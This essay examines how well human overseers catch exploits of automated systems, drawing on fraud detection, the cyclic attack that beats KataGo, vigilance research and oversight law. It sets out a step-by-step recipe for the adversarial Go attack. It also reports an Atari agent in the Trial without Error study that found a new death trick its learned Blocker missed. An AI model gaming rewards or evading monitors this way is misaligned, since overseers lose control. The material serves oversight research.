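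This does little against an exploit, because investigators see only the payments the model flags, and an exploit works by keeping fraudulent payments from being flagged. The bank learns about those frauds only if customers report them, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* adds that cardholders rarely check their statements, so some frauds never receive a label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from labels that are merely late. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and the true outcome, an estimate from the known cases is out of date but otherwise sound. But if either affects which outcomes become known, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer may not correct it.

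One remedy is to have investigators also check a random sample of approved payments. This removes the bias, but detection is slow when fraud is rare. If they check 1,000 random payments a day and accept one false alarm a month, they will take about eight days to notice a rise in the fraud rate from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, which is hardly faster than waiting for customers to complain.

### Signals that come before the results

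An overseer can also watch for signs that usually accompany an attack and are visible at once, such as a burst of payments on one card. Suppose 1 percent of payments normally come within a minute of the previous payment on the same card, and the attack raises that share to 1.05 percent. Each payment's timing is much weaker evidence than knowing whether the payment is fraudulent, but the overseer doesn't have to wait for it. The table compares signals for the same attack, at 100 payments a second and about one false alarm every 34 days. It assumes that fraudulent payments are discovered as quickly as the compromised cards above, and that all of them are known after ten days.

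| What the chart counts | Average time to alarm | Extra frauds by then |
|---|---|---|
| All frauds, if known at once | 14 minutes | 43 |
| All frauds, known after ten days | 10 days | 43,000 |
| The 30 percent of frauds known within a day | 25 hours | 4,400 |
| The 1 percent of frauds known within an hour | 13 hours | 2,300 |
| Payments within a minute of the last one on the card | 1.6 hours | 290 |

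Waiting for complete information is by far the worst choice here. Using even the 1 percent of frauds that come to light within an hour cuts the delay from ten days to 13 hours, provided that victims of the new attack report it as quickly as victims usually do.

Several signs together can reveal an attack that no single payment would. Stotsky (2025), in *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud*, defines a fraud attack as a short run of fraudulent payments on a card. These attacks often start with small amounts, which a check on payment size misses, so his method gives risk points for short gaps between payments, unusual hours, technical errors, wrong security codes and types of shop that thieves favour. When the total passes a threshold, the system cuts the card's spending limit to zero for about as long as an attack usually lasts. There is often time to do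 this. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, more than 90 percent of accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud.

Stotsky's evidence is thin, however. He used about 24 million payments simulated by IBM, so the attacks follow whatever patterns the simulation contained. He illustrates the method on two attacks and gives no hit rate or false alarm rate.

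Early signals depend on guesses about how the exploiter behaves, and the exploiter can change that behaviour. A thief can easily stay out of the burst count by waiting two minutes between payments, but the cardholder may still dispute the payments. Innocent events can also look like attacks, as when concert tickets go on sale and thousands of people make several purchases in a minute.

User reports are harder to evade, but they only work if a victim notices. The fake Facebook accounts that collected 46,500 email addresses did their victims no visible harm, and a game program has no customers to complain. A program's own confidence can also fail to reveal an exploit, as when KataGo badly misjudged the positions in which it was losing.

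Overseers can also search for repeated patterns without specifying them beforehand. In *FraudJudger*, Deng and Ruan (2019) criticise payment platforms for updating their rules only after a new kind of fraud has caused visible damage. Their program compresses each user's record of logins, devices and payments into a few numbers, without using fraud labels, and groups similar users together. Analysts can then look within the suspicious groups for fraudsters whom the existing rules miss. This part of the program runs offline, so it can find a slow fraud that has been going on for weeks but can't stop a quick one. It also relies on exploiters resembling one another, so a single thief who behaves like an ordinary customer would probably go unnoticed until the cardholder complained.

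## Recognising an exploit by sight: amateurs and the KataGo weakness

To save the current round, an overseer has to recognise the exploit from the play, before the result is known. Researchers have documented this best for KataGo, the Go program that lost almost every game to a much weaker one. The winning trick leaves a large, unusual shape on the board, often for more than a hundred moves, and amateurs can learn to spot it. It is less clear whether someone supervising KataGo would have spotted it in time, because the people who studied the trick were playing the games or analysing them afterwards.

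### Liberties, capture and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to it along the grid lines are its *liberties*. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

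An *eye* is an empty point that a group completely surrounds. An opponent can play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty. A group with one eye is vulnerable, since the opponent can fill every other liberty first and the eye last. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both in one turn. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it can't escape capture. Dead stones usually stay on the board until the end, because there is no hurry to capture them.

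When two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties. Suppose a large black group has nine liberties, a small white group inside it has three, and they share none. Black needs three moves to capture the small group, so Black can ignore White's threats for a while. If it is Black's turn and the large group is down to three liberties, Black still wins the race by starting now. If Black plays elsewhere once more, White captures the large group five moves later.

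### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues' program beats KataGo by creating a race of this kind and making KataGo start too late. They call it the cyclic attack, because KataGo's stones form a closed ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of their paper, gives a recipe that a strong player can follow:

1. Place a small group in an area the program controls, with barely enough room to make eyes.
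2. Let the program surround it, so that the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring, so that it can't connect to the program's other stones.
4. Fill the ring's liberties while the program plays elsewhere.
5. Capture the ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game.

The attacker doesn't need to hide any of this. A program that is far ahead often plays small, safe moves, so an overseer who sees KataGo neglect the ring could think the program is protecting a big lead.

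In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker, playing White, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. A strong human in Black's position would also have had a large advantage. On move 20 the attacker began a square of four stones in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. From move 74 it used them to begin surrounding a black group in the top left that had looped round and joined up with itself, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo could have saved the group as late as move 189, with moves that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and had no hope of recovery in the remaining 109 moves.

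More computing helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. A Go program's search is measured in *visits*, the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against it. That version included a rule against passing too early, which blocked a different exploit. At 10 million visits the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

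In the discussion below the explainer, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested why the ring causes trouble. In his account, KataGo's neural network adds up a group's liberties by passing partial counts from each point to its neighbours. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can circulate, and the network may add the same liberties two or three times. In the race above, three liberties might then count as nine, and the large group would look safe just when Black has to act. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reported the same weakness in a program with a different network design, so his explanation is probably incomplete. An overseer can still learn that a large ring is dangerous without knowing exactly why.

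### KataGo's confidence during the attack

KataGo estimates its chance of winning on every move, but in the cyclic attack this estimate falls too late for a supervisor watching it to step in. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, then abruptly switched to predicting a loss, often one move before the attacker captured the ring.

The team's Go expert also measured how many moves before the capture KataGo lost its last chance to win. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo at lower visits, where the shortest was three moves, and 8.4 moves in 25 games at 10 million visits. An alarm tied to KataGo's confidence would therefore usually sound five to seven moves after its last chance to win. The larger gap at 10 million visits also suggests that when KataGo searches further ahead, the attacker learns to set traps that become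 inescapable earlier.

In some games, KataGo's estimate of the outcome swung wildly before settling on a loss, as it did between moves 248 and 272 of one game. A person watching the estimate would notice the swings but would still have to work out which part of the board was causing them.

The overseer might instead get a second opinion, most easily from KataGo itself with more visits. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, the expert found the last position from which it could still have won. At 500,000 visits, KataGo's first choice was a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in all five positions tested from games it had lost at 1 million visits, KataGo chose a losing move even with 1 billion visits.

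Consulting the other Go programs available would have given an overseer false reassurance. Wu tried similar test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had built, and all three badly misjudged them, as KataGo had. Drexler's idea that independent systems could check one another depends on them having different weaknesses, but these programs had learned in much the same way.

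An overseer can run a quick test for the exploit, but only if they already suspect the ring. They copy the position, change a stone or two so that the ring no longer closes, and have the program evaluate it again. Tseng and colleagues did this with their own program on a small board, in a position that Black was winning. The program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning with the ring closed, and 1.7 percent after they swapped one stone to break it. Swapping a stone that barely matters to a human player shouldn't change the estimate that much, so the overseer can tell from the jump that the program is wrong and where the error lies. Wu found the same pattern in KataGo, even when he kept other features of the position the same.

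### People as attackers and defenders

Most of the evidence about people comes from two members of the research team. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, studied the attacking program's games and then used its method with no computer help. The explainer puts his playing strength at roughly that of an international master in chess, so he isn't a typical amateur. *Human games*, a page on the team's website, lists his results:

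| Opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot and then the strongest bot available on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 |
| The same bot with a nine-stone head start | Won |
| Leela Zero at 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo at 100,000 visits | Won the example game |
| Leela Zero at 100,000 visits | Won the example game |

Pelrine captured the ring even in his one loss to JBXKata005, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The nine-stone game is perhaps the most striking, since a top professional with that head start would beat almost any human or machine.

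In February 2023, Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* relayed a Financial Times report of the 14 wins in 15. Pelrine described the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He said of the ring, "As a human, it would be quite easy to spot."

Other people soon repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues report that players have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai as well as KataGo. A post in the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) mentions a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, who had reported success about two months earlier. This single report is unchecked, but it suggests that the attack doesn't require Pelrine's skill.

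The novice who beat the attacking program was Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors. He won by 65.5 points with White and 36.5 with Black, but he had helped to create the program, so he knew better than most what it was likely to do. Its rank of about 17 kyu on a public server is a fairer test, and suggests that beginners can lose to it while club players should beat it easily. The program also modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, though the team doubts that a better model would have helped much.

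Tseng and colleagues go further, claiming that an amateur could defend against the cyclic attacks "virtually 100% of the time". The defender captures the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The small group has few liberties and can't prevent this, so the move is easy to find. However, they present the claim as expert judgment and didn't test it on amateurs.

Their judgment also depends on who decides when the human should act. Tseng and colleagues ask whether an all-knowing observer could pick a moment at which an ordinary player, without hindsight, would reliably do better than the program. They chose this set-up because a person picking the moment alone would need either to anticipate the program's failures, which they consider unrealistic in many cases, or to play better than the program throughout. The claim of virtually 100 percent applies to a player whom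 the observer has already told when to step in, whereas an overseer must pick the moment alone.

Skill may even make it harder to see when to intervene. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This normally wastes moves, but it would defeat the cyclic attack by accident. Players lose the habit as they improve, and a strong overseer might judge the small group inside the ring dead and see no reason to capture it.

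### Known and unknown exploits

Many people studied KataGo's games closely for about three years, apparently without anybody exploiting the ring. This suggests that people don't easily discover such an exploit just by watching, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they rarely had a chance to see one of these rings. Wu estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind arise in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually news in the Go world.

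The weakness wasn't completely unknown. Wu wrote on the Go forum that the problem with rings first came to light around 2020 or 2021, when he found that several other programs shared it. But according to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could produce these rings on demand. A developer can reasonably leave a misjudgement alone if the position almost never comes up, but not once an opponent learns to create that position in every game.

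People recognise an exploit much faster once they know the pattern. In a match against Tseng and colleagues' program, the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening, and took a large early lead before winning. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening, so the researchers could identify the problem from one game. They asked Li to avoid the opening in the second game, and he lost. By contrast, the chart in the earlier Go example takes about three games and doesn't show the cause.

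People who know the ring should also be able to deal with variations of it. Later attacks on retrained versions of KataGo use rings of different sizes with different shapes inside, but Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult it is to defend.

However, recognising a known exploit may not require a human. A short program could look for a large ring-shaped group of one colour that encloses opposing stones, and alert the overseer or have KataGo capture the stones inside. False alarms would be uncommon. If one opponent in 1,000 used the attack and always produced a ring, and rings appeared in one in 1,000 other games, about half of all alarms would be real attacks. People are more valuable for noticing exploits that nobody has described yet, and the Go results provide the least evidence about those.

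Human overseers can also miss an exploit if they judge the game by different rules from the machine's. The first weakness that Wang and colleagues found was in KataGo without search. The attacker secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo, which estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent, passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have treated the scattered stones as dead and declared KataGo the winner. Under the computer rules in use, however, those stones prevented the area around them from counting for KataGo, so it lost. Gleave and colleagues say that some Go players doubted whether this was a real exploit. An overseer could have caught it only by knowing the scoring rules in detail.

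### How long an overseer would have had

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues had a person oversee a live KataGo game with the power to change its moves. Pelrine was an attacker who could choose when to strike and risked only losing a game. Tony Wang was defending his own stones and had no stronger player's moves to defer to. The published games still give a rough idea of how much time an overseer would have had.

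In the game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the encirclement began at move 74, and KataGo's last chance was move 189. If the start of the encirclement counts as the first visible sign, an overseer had 115 moves in which to intervene, including 58 KataGo turns when they could have replaced its choice. That is just under an hour at 30 seconds a move, or just under ten minutes at five seconds a move. Someone who already knew the attack could have become suspicious as early as move 20, when the four stones began to appear.

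Pelrine's games allow a stricter estimate, because Wang and colleagues give the move by which he had surrounded the ring and a later move by which the program had definitely lost it.

| Pelrine's opponent | Small group in place | Ring surrounded | Ring lost by | Moves in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 | 88 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 | 43 |
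| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 189 | 56 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone head start | 38 | 141 | 227 | 86 |

An overseer who noticed nothing until the ring was surrounded would have had at most 43 to 88 moves to prevent the loss, or about 21 to 44 minutes at 30 seconds a move. The true figures are somewhat lower, because the table records when the loss was certain, and the last chance to prevent it came earlier.

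This should be enough time for an overseer who knows the attack. They can see the ring, count the liberties on both sides and check their suspicion by breaking the ring on a copy of the board. Someone who doesn't know the attack may let most of that time pass, because the program is far ahead, its win looks nearly certain, and it loses nothing important until late in the game. They might first worry when the ring is almost out of liberties, and by then the program may have lost the race.

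The overseer would probably also need to play more than one move. In the simple race described earlier, Black needs three moves to capture the small group. The overseer would have to play all three, because KataGo would still detect no threat and couldn't be relied on to finish the capture.

Unnecessary intervention can also do harm, but how much depends on the state of the game. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, White receives 6.5 points for moving second, so wasting a move at the start loses about 13 points, the difference between moving first and second. That is often enough to lose an even game. During a cyclic attack, KataGo is usually so far ahead that it could waste several moves and still win. An overseer therefore risks very little by capturing the stones inside a suspicious ring while the program has a big lead.

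### A trial that would settle it

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would take the 2022 version of KataGo, have it play a mixture of ordinary opponents and the attacking program, and let a person replace its moves at any time. They could recruit overseers ranging from beginners to professionals and divide them at random into four groups:

- The first would know only that they are supervising a strong program.
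- The second would also know that an opponent may be exploiting it, but not how.
- The third would spend ten minutes learning about the ring.
- The fourth would know nothing about the ring, but an expert would tell them when to take over, as in Tseng and colleagues' definition.

If overseers in the fourth group saved the game and those in the second didn't, the obstacle would be noticing the attack. If the third group did as well as the fourth, a short lesson would be enough to overcome that obstacle. Researchers should record the move at which each overseer first became suspicious and compare it with the last move that could have saved the ring. The final result alone wouldn't show whether an overseer noticed too late or noticed in time and chose a bad move.

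A test of overseers wouldn't need many attacked games, because KataGo alone wins only about 3 percent of them at 4,096 visits. If a group of overseers won four of 20, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since KataGo alone would win at least four about three times in 1,000.

Measuring the harm from unnecessary interventions would take far more games. If KataGo won half its games against an equal opponent and an overseer's interventions lowered that to 45 percent, researchers would need about 1,600 games with an overseer and another 1,600 without to detect the difference reliably. It would be easier to have KataGo estimate how many points it lost each time the overseer replaced its move, and these estimates should be accurate enough on boards with no ring.

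The ring is also now too well known to fairly test whether people can recognise an unfamiliar exploit. A fair test would need a new attacker whose method was kept secret, and overseers who had never seen it play. It would also need many ordinary games for every attacked one, because people who expect frequent attacks watch more closely than people who rarely see one.

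## How well people watch automated systems

The people who learned to spot the cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo knew there was something to find. An overseer on an ordinary shift often spends hours watching a system that is nearly always right, and has to stay ready for a failure that may not happen that month. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth set out to find how long an airborne radar operator could usefully watch a screen.

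### The fall in attention over a watch

Mackworth gave people a task anyone could do. They watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one a second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps. As Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants missed far more skips after the first 30 minutes and did no better for the rest of the session, which lasted up to two hours. Those who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

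Mackworth also tried other ways of keeping people alert. One group waited for a telephone call while watching the clock. Waiting made them worse at spotting skips, but they improved sharply when the call came an hour later and the caller encouraged them to try harder. Another group watched a second display, on which an aircraft seemed to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect.

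*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, concludes from Mackworth's work that interruptions, rest and feedback can reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be attentive doesn't. The telephone call was both an interruption and a plea for effort, so it can't show by itself which one had the effect. But an experiment by Jenkins in 1958 supports the review's reading. He interrupted one group for 30 seconds every five minutes, and their detection rate fell much less than that of an uninterrupted group.

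Detection rates fall substantially over time but don't collapse. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories where about 30 signals an hour appeared. In one, the share of signals that observers detected fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just over 50 percent, within 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other. Even fresh observers missed between about 15 and 33 percent of the signals, although they knew exactly what a signal looked like, unlike an overseer waiting for an unfamiliar exploit.

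### Hit rate, false alarm rate and the threshold

An overseer's *hit rate* is the share of real exploitation they flag, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of normal cases they flag. Neither number means much without the other, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people supervising AI. They argue that effective oversight consists of reliably detecting errors and then intervening effectively. How well a person detects errors depends on their *sensitivity* (how well they can tell bad outputs from good ones) and their *response bias* (how readily they raise an alarm).

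Suppose that each case strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious, and that we can put a number on this impression. Normal cases average 0 and exploited cases average *d*′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The overseer raises an alarm whenever the number exceeds a threshold *c*. Then

hit rate = Φ(*d*′ − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Sensitivity is *d*′, and the overseer's response bias determines *c*. The table shows what an overseer with a *d*′ of 2 would achieve if 10 of every 10,000 cases were exploited.

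| Threshold *c* | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 1,585 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 227 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 1.6 | 13 | 11% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more attacks. At the strictest threshold, the overseer misses more than eight attacks in ten, and about nine alarms in ten are still false. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a needless intervention.

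Only better sensitivity improves one rate without worsening the other. If *d*′ rose to 3, an overseer with a threshold of 2 would catch 84 percent of attacks with the same 227 false alarms. Teaching an overseer about KataGo's ring should raise *d*′ by showing how dangerous positions differ from safe ones. Telling the overseer to be more careful probably just lowers *c*.

The same theory helps to explain why people miss more signals as a watch goes on. Suppose an overseer starts with a *d*′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, and the hit rate then drops from 84 to 69 percent. The drop could have any of these causes:

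| What changed during the watch | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| The threshold rose from 1 to 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity fell from 2 to 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| The overseer stopped looking 18 percent of the time | 69% | 13% |

A manager who records only the hit rate can't tell whether an overseer misses attacks because their mind has wandered or because they have become too reluctant to raise an alarm. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of vigilance research that ignores response bias. A short interruption might help an overseer whose mind has wandered, but it won't necessarily help one who is too reluctant to raise an alarm.

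Researchers still disagree about which cause matters most. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that observers in many studies raise almost no false alarms, which can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Researchers who reanalysed one large study in 2022 found evidence that people had lapses, in which they failed to respond, rather than a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity might fall in some tasks.

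People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), described by Klein and Feltmate, people looked at rows of six disks and were asked to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent, and both hits and false alarms increased with it. Craig's explanation, based on a 1978 analysis of 30 studies, is that people start out expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer and fewer until their reports are about as common as real signals.

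This would be a bad habit in someone overseeing a system that is nearly always right. If attacks make up one case in 1,000 and the overseer in the example starts to flag about one case in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 3.1 and the hit rate falls to about 13 percent. An organisation could counter this by planting known test cases, which would make signals more common and let managers tell overseers what they had missed. But the performance of Mackworth's participants fell even though they saw a signal about once in 100 steps.

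### Trusting the machine too much

Unlike the clock in Mackworth's test, a narrow AI makes decisions, usually better than its overseer would, and this creates additional problems for oversight.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described several ironies that arise when people operate industrial plants and other automated systems. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises two of her examples. Designers try to eliminate the operator but leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job more reliably, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

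*Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post that shares her title, quotes her conclusion from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She inferred that people can't monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so a machine has to do it. The post applies this to drivers whom a car maker expects to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. Taking over is also hard because operators learn how a process works by running it and seeing the results, and they lose that practice when the process is automated.

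Bainbridge's argument is most convincing when an overseer has to do the machine's whole job after a failure. An overseer who takes over from a Go program for the rest of an even game needs to be a strong player, and regular play against weaker opponents may not be enough practice. To counter the cyclic attack, however, the overseer only needs to recognise the ring and capture the stones inside it, which is a much easier skill to maintain.

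*Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a reliable machine too little, and *automation bias* is the tendency to follow its advice too readily. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A fraud analyst who also answers customers' calls is therefore more prone to complacency than one who only monitors the model.

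In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. They studied how people respond when a machine first fails after working properly many times, which is the situation an overseer faces when an exploiter first attacks. Many exploits produce missing advice, as when a fraud model approves a stolen card and the analyst gets no alert. KataGo gives incorrect advice when its estimate of its winning chances implies that a doomed group is safe.

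Overseers can also lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Slides from NASA's online academy link this loss to poor responses when automation fails. According to the slides, more automation brings greater benefits when it works but also greater problems when it fails. The slides recommend transparency, or showing the operator what the machine is doing and why, so that the operator can keep up.

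The evidence for transparency is mixed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither transparency nor explanations guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. When a system is being exploited, a display of its own evaluation will also repeat its mistake, as KataGo's estimate of its winning chances did during the cyclic attack. A display of each large group's liberties, counted by a simple separate program, would have been more useful.

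### People blocking an AI's moves in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could stop an AI from ever making a disastrous move. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train programs on three Atari video games. For each game they chose an outcome to count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the program moved its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
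- In Space Invaders, it shot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it lost a life on the first level.

For the first 4.5 hours, a person, one of two researchers, watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the researchers' decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

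Programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

These were favourable conditions for the overseers. They had defined the catastrophes themselves, the game paused for them, and they could avert each catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game. The program also attempted a catastrophic action about once every 166 observations in Pong, so they got plenty of practice. Saunders and colleagues note that the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before a point is lost in Pong, and the same may be true of losses in harder games. In the cyclic attack in Go, the overseer can intervene late but not at the last moment.

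The Road Runner failure is the most relevant to exploits. Programs often learn to score more by dying at a precise moment, so that they repeat the first level instead of struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the pursuing Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because its training data included nothing like it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

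The researchers found the trick by watching videos, and people can probably recognise such behaviour easily, but by then no person was overseeing the game. The researchers also checked the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels, which recorded whether the overseer had blocked each action. They spent 20 minutes correcting these, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth. The overseers had apparently made errors that helped the program get around their oversight, even though the game was slowed down and they had chosen which failure to watch for.

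Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much watching a person would have to do:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The middle number, the observations per catastrophe, grows as the program improves and causes fewer catastrophes. If the program had already learned to avoid nearly all of them, the number would have been about 100,000, and training the Blocker would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or 330 eight-hour working days. The researchers suggest having the person watch only when the program is near danger or in unfamiliar territory. This requires a detector that never misses a new kind of catastrophe, and a real detector might miss an exploit.

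### What the frameworks ask of an overseer

Recent work on human oversight tries to specify the conditions in which it can succeed. Gaube and colleagues, who worked across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, build partly on Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Their framework treats monitoring as signal detection and sets out conditions for monitoring and for intervening. An overseer of KataGo during the cyclic attack could fail on any of them:

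| Condition | What the overseer needs | How an overseer of KataGo could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant signs, early enough | Relying on a winning estimate that drops too late |
| Information detection | To notice the signs | Losing interest in a game that looks won |
| Information interpretation | To know what the signs mean | Judging the small group inside the ring dead |
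| Oversight capability | Authority, skill and willingness to act | Not daring to overrule a stronger player |
| Intervention feasibility | An action that still works | Starting to capture after KataGo has lost the race |

A usable interface helps mostly with the first three, and enough time matters for all five. The framework also separates people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who study results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. A third group enforces legal and contractual obligations. This division suits fraud detection, since an attack may appear only in the totals. Because the roles are separate, an analyst who sees something odd needs a quick way to reach someone who can change the model.

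Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied how overseers experience their work. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who supervised an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week, drawn from the assistant's exchanges with 159 students, and gave feedback on its answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and boring, and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor noticed that they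 had judged a behaviour to be a problem in one conversation but not in another, which suggests that their threshold for a problem was shifting.

In week 9 the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. Tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had said. The tutors valued choosing conversations, and sharing them created a sense of community. Ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the job and the system, rose for all but one tutor. But the tutors still didn't know whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's actions and the system's behaviour.

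The study had only eight participants and didn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, its results fit with the vigilance research, in which feedback was one of the few things that reduced the decline in vigilance. One tutor wanted more frequent and immediate comments on their feedback. The overseer of a fraud model has a worse version of this problem because of label delay, the wait to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent.

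Faas and colleagues also warn against requiring a person to approve every output, a common way of keeping people involved. A person who approves outputs routinely becomes one more step in the process and provides no oversight. The overseer they describe stands outside the process and steps in when it goes wrong.

### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The systems the Act classes as high-risk can include AI that grades students, but not a Go program. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected behaviour, and interpret its outputs correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias and be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. The EU has postponed the requirements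 for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

A designer can provide some of these abilities directly. An engineer can test a stop button in an afternoon, for example. Detecting anomalies depends on the people as well as the system, and the critics concentrate on this part of the law. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, says that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent an automated system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also open to doubt, because Mackworth's warning about the danger zone made no difference to his participants. Their task didn't involve trusting a machine, but the result gives little reason to expect a warning to be enough.

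Bad oversight can be worse than none if people rely on it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that requiring human oversight by law creates trust that overseers can't justify. Gaube and colleagues cite similar arguments by Ben Green, who has written about oversight of government algorithms. They add that organisations may blame individual overseers for failures they had no real power to prevent.

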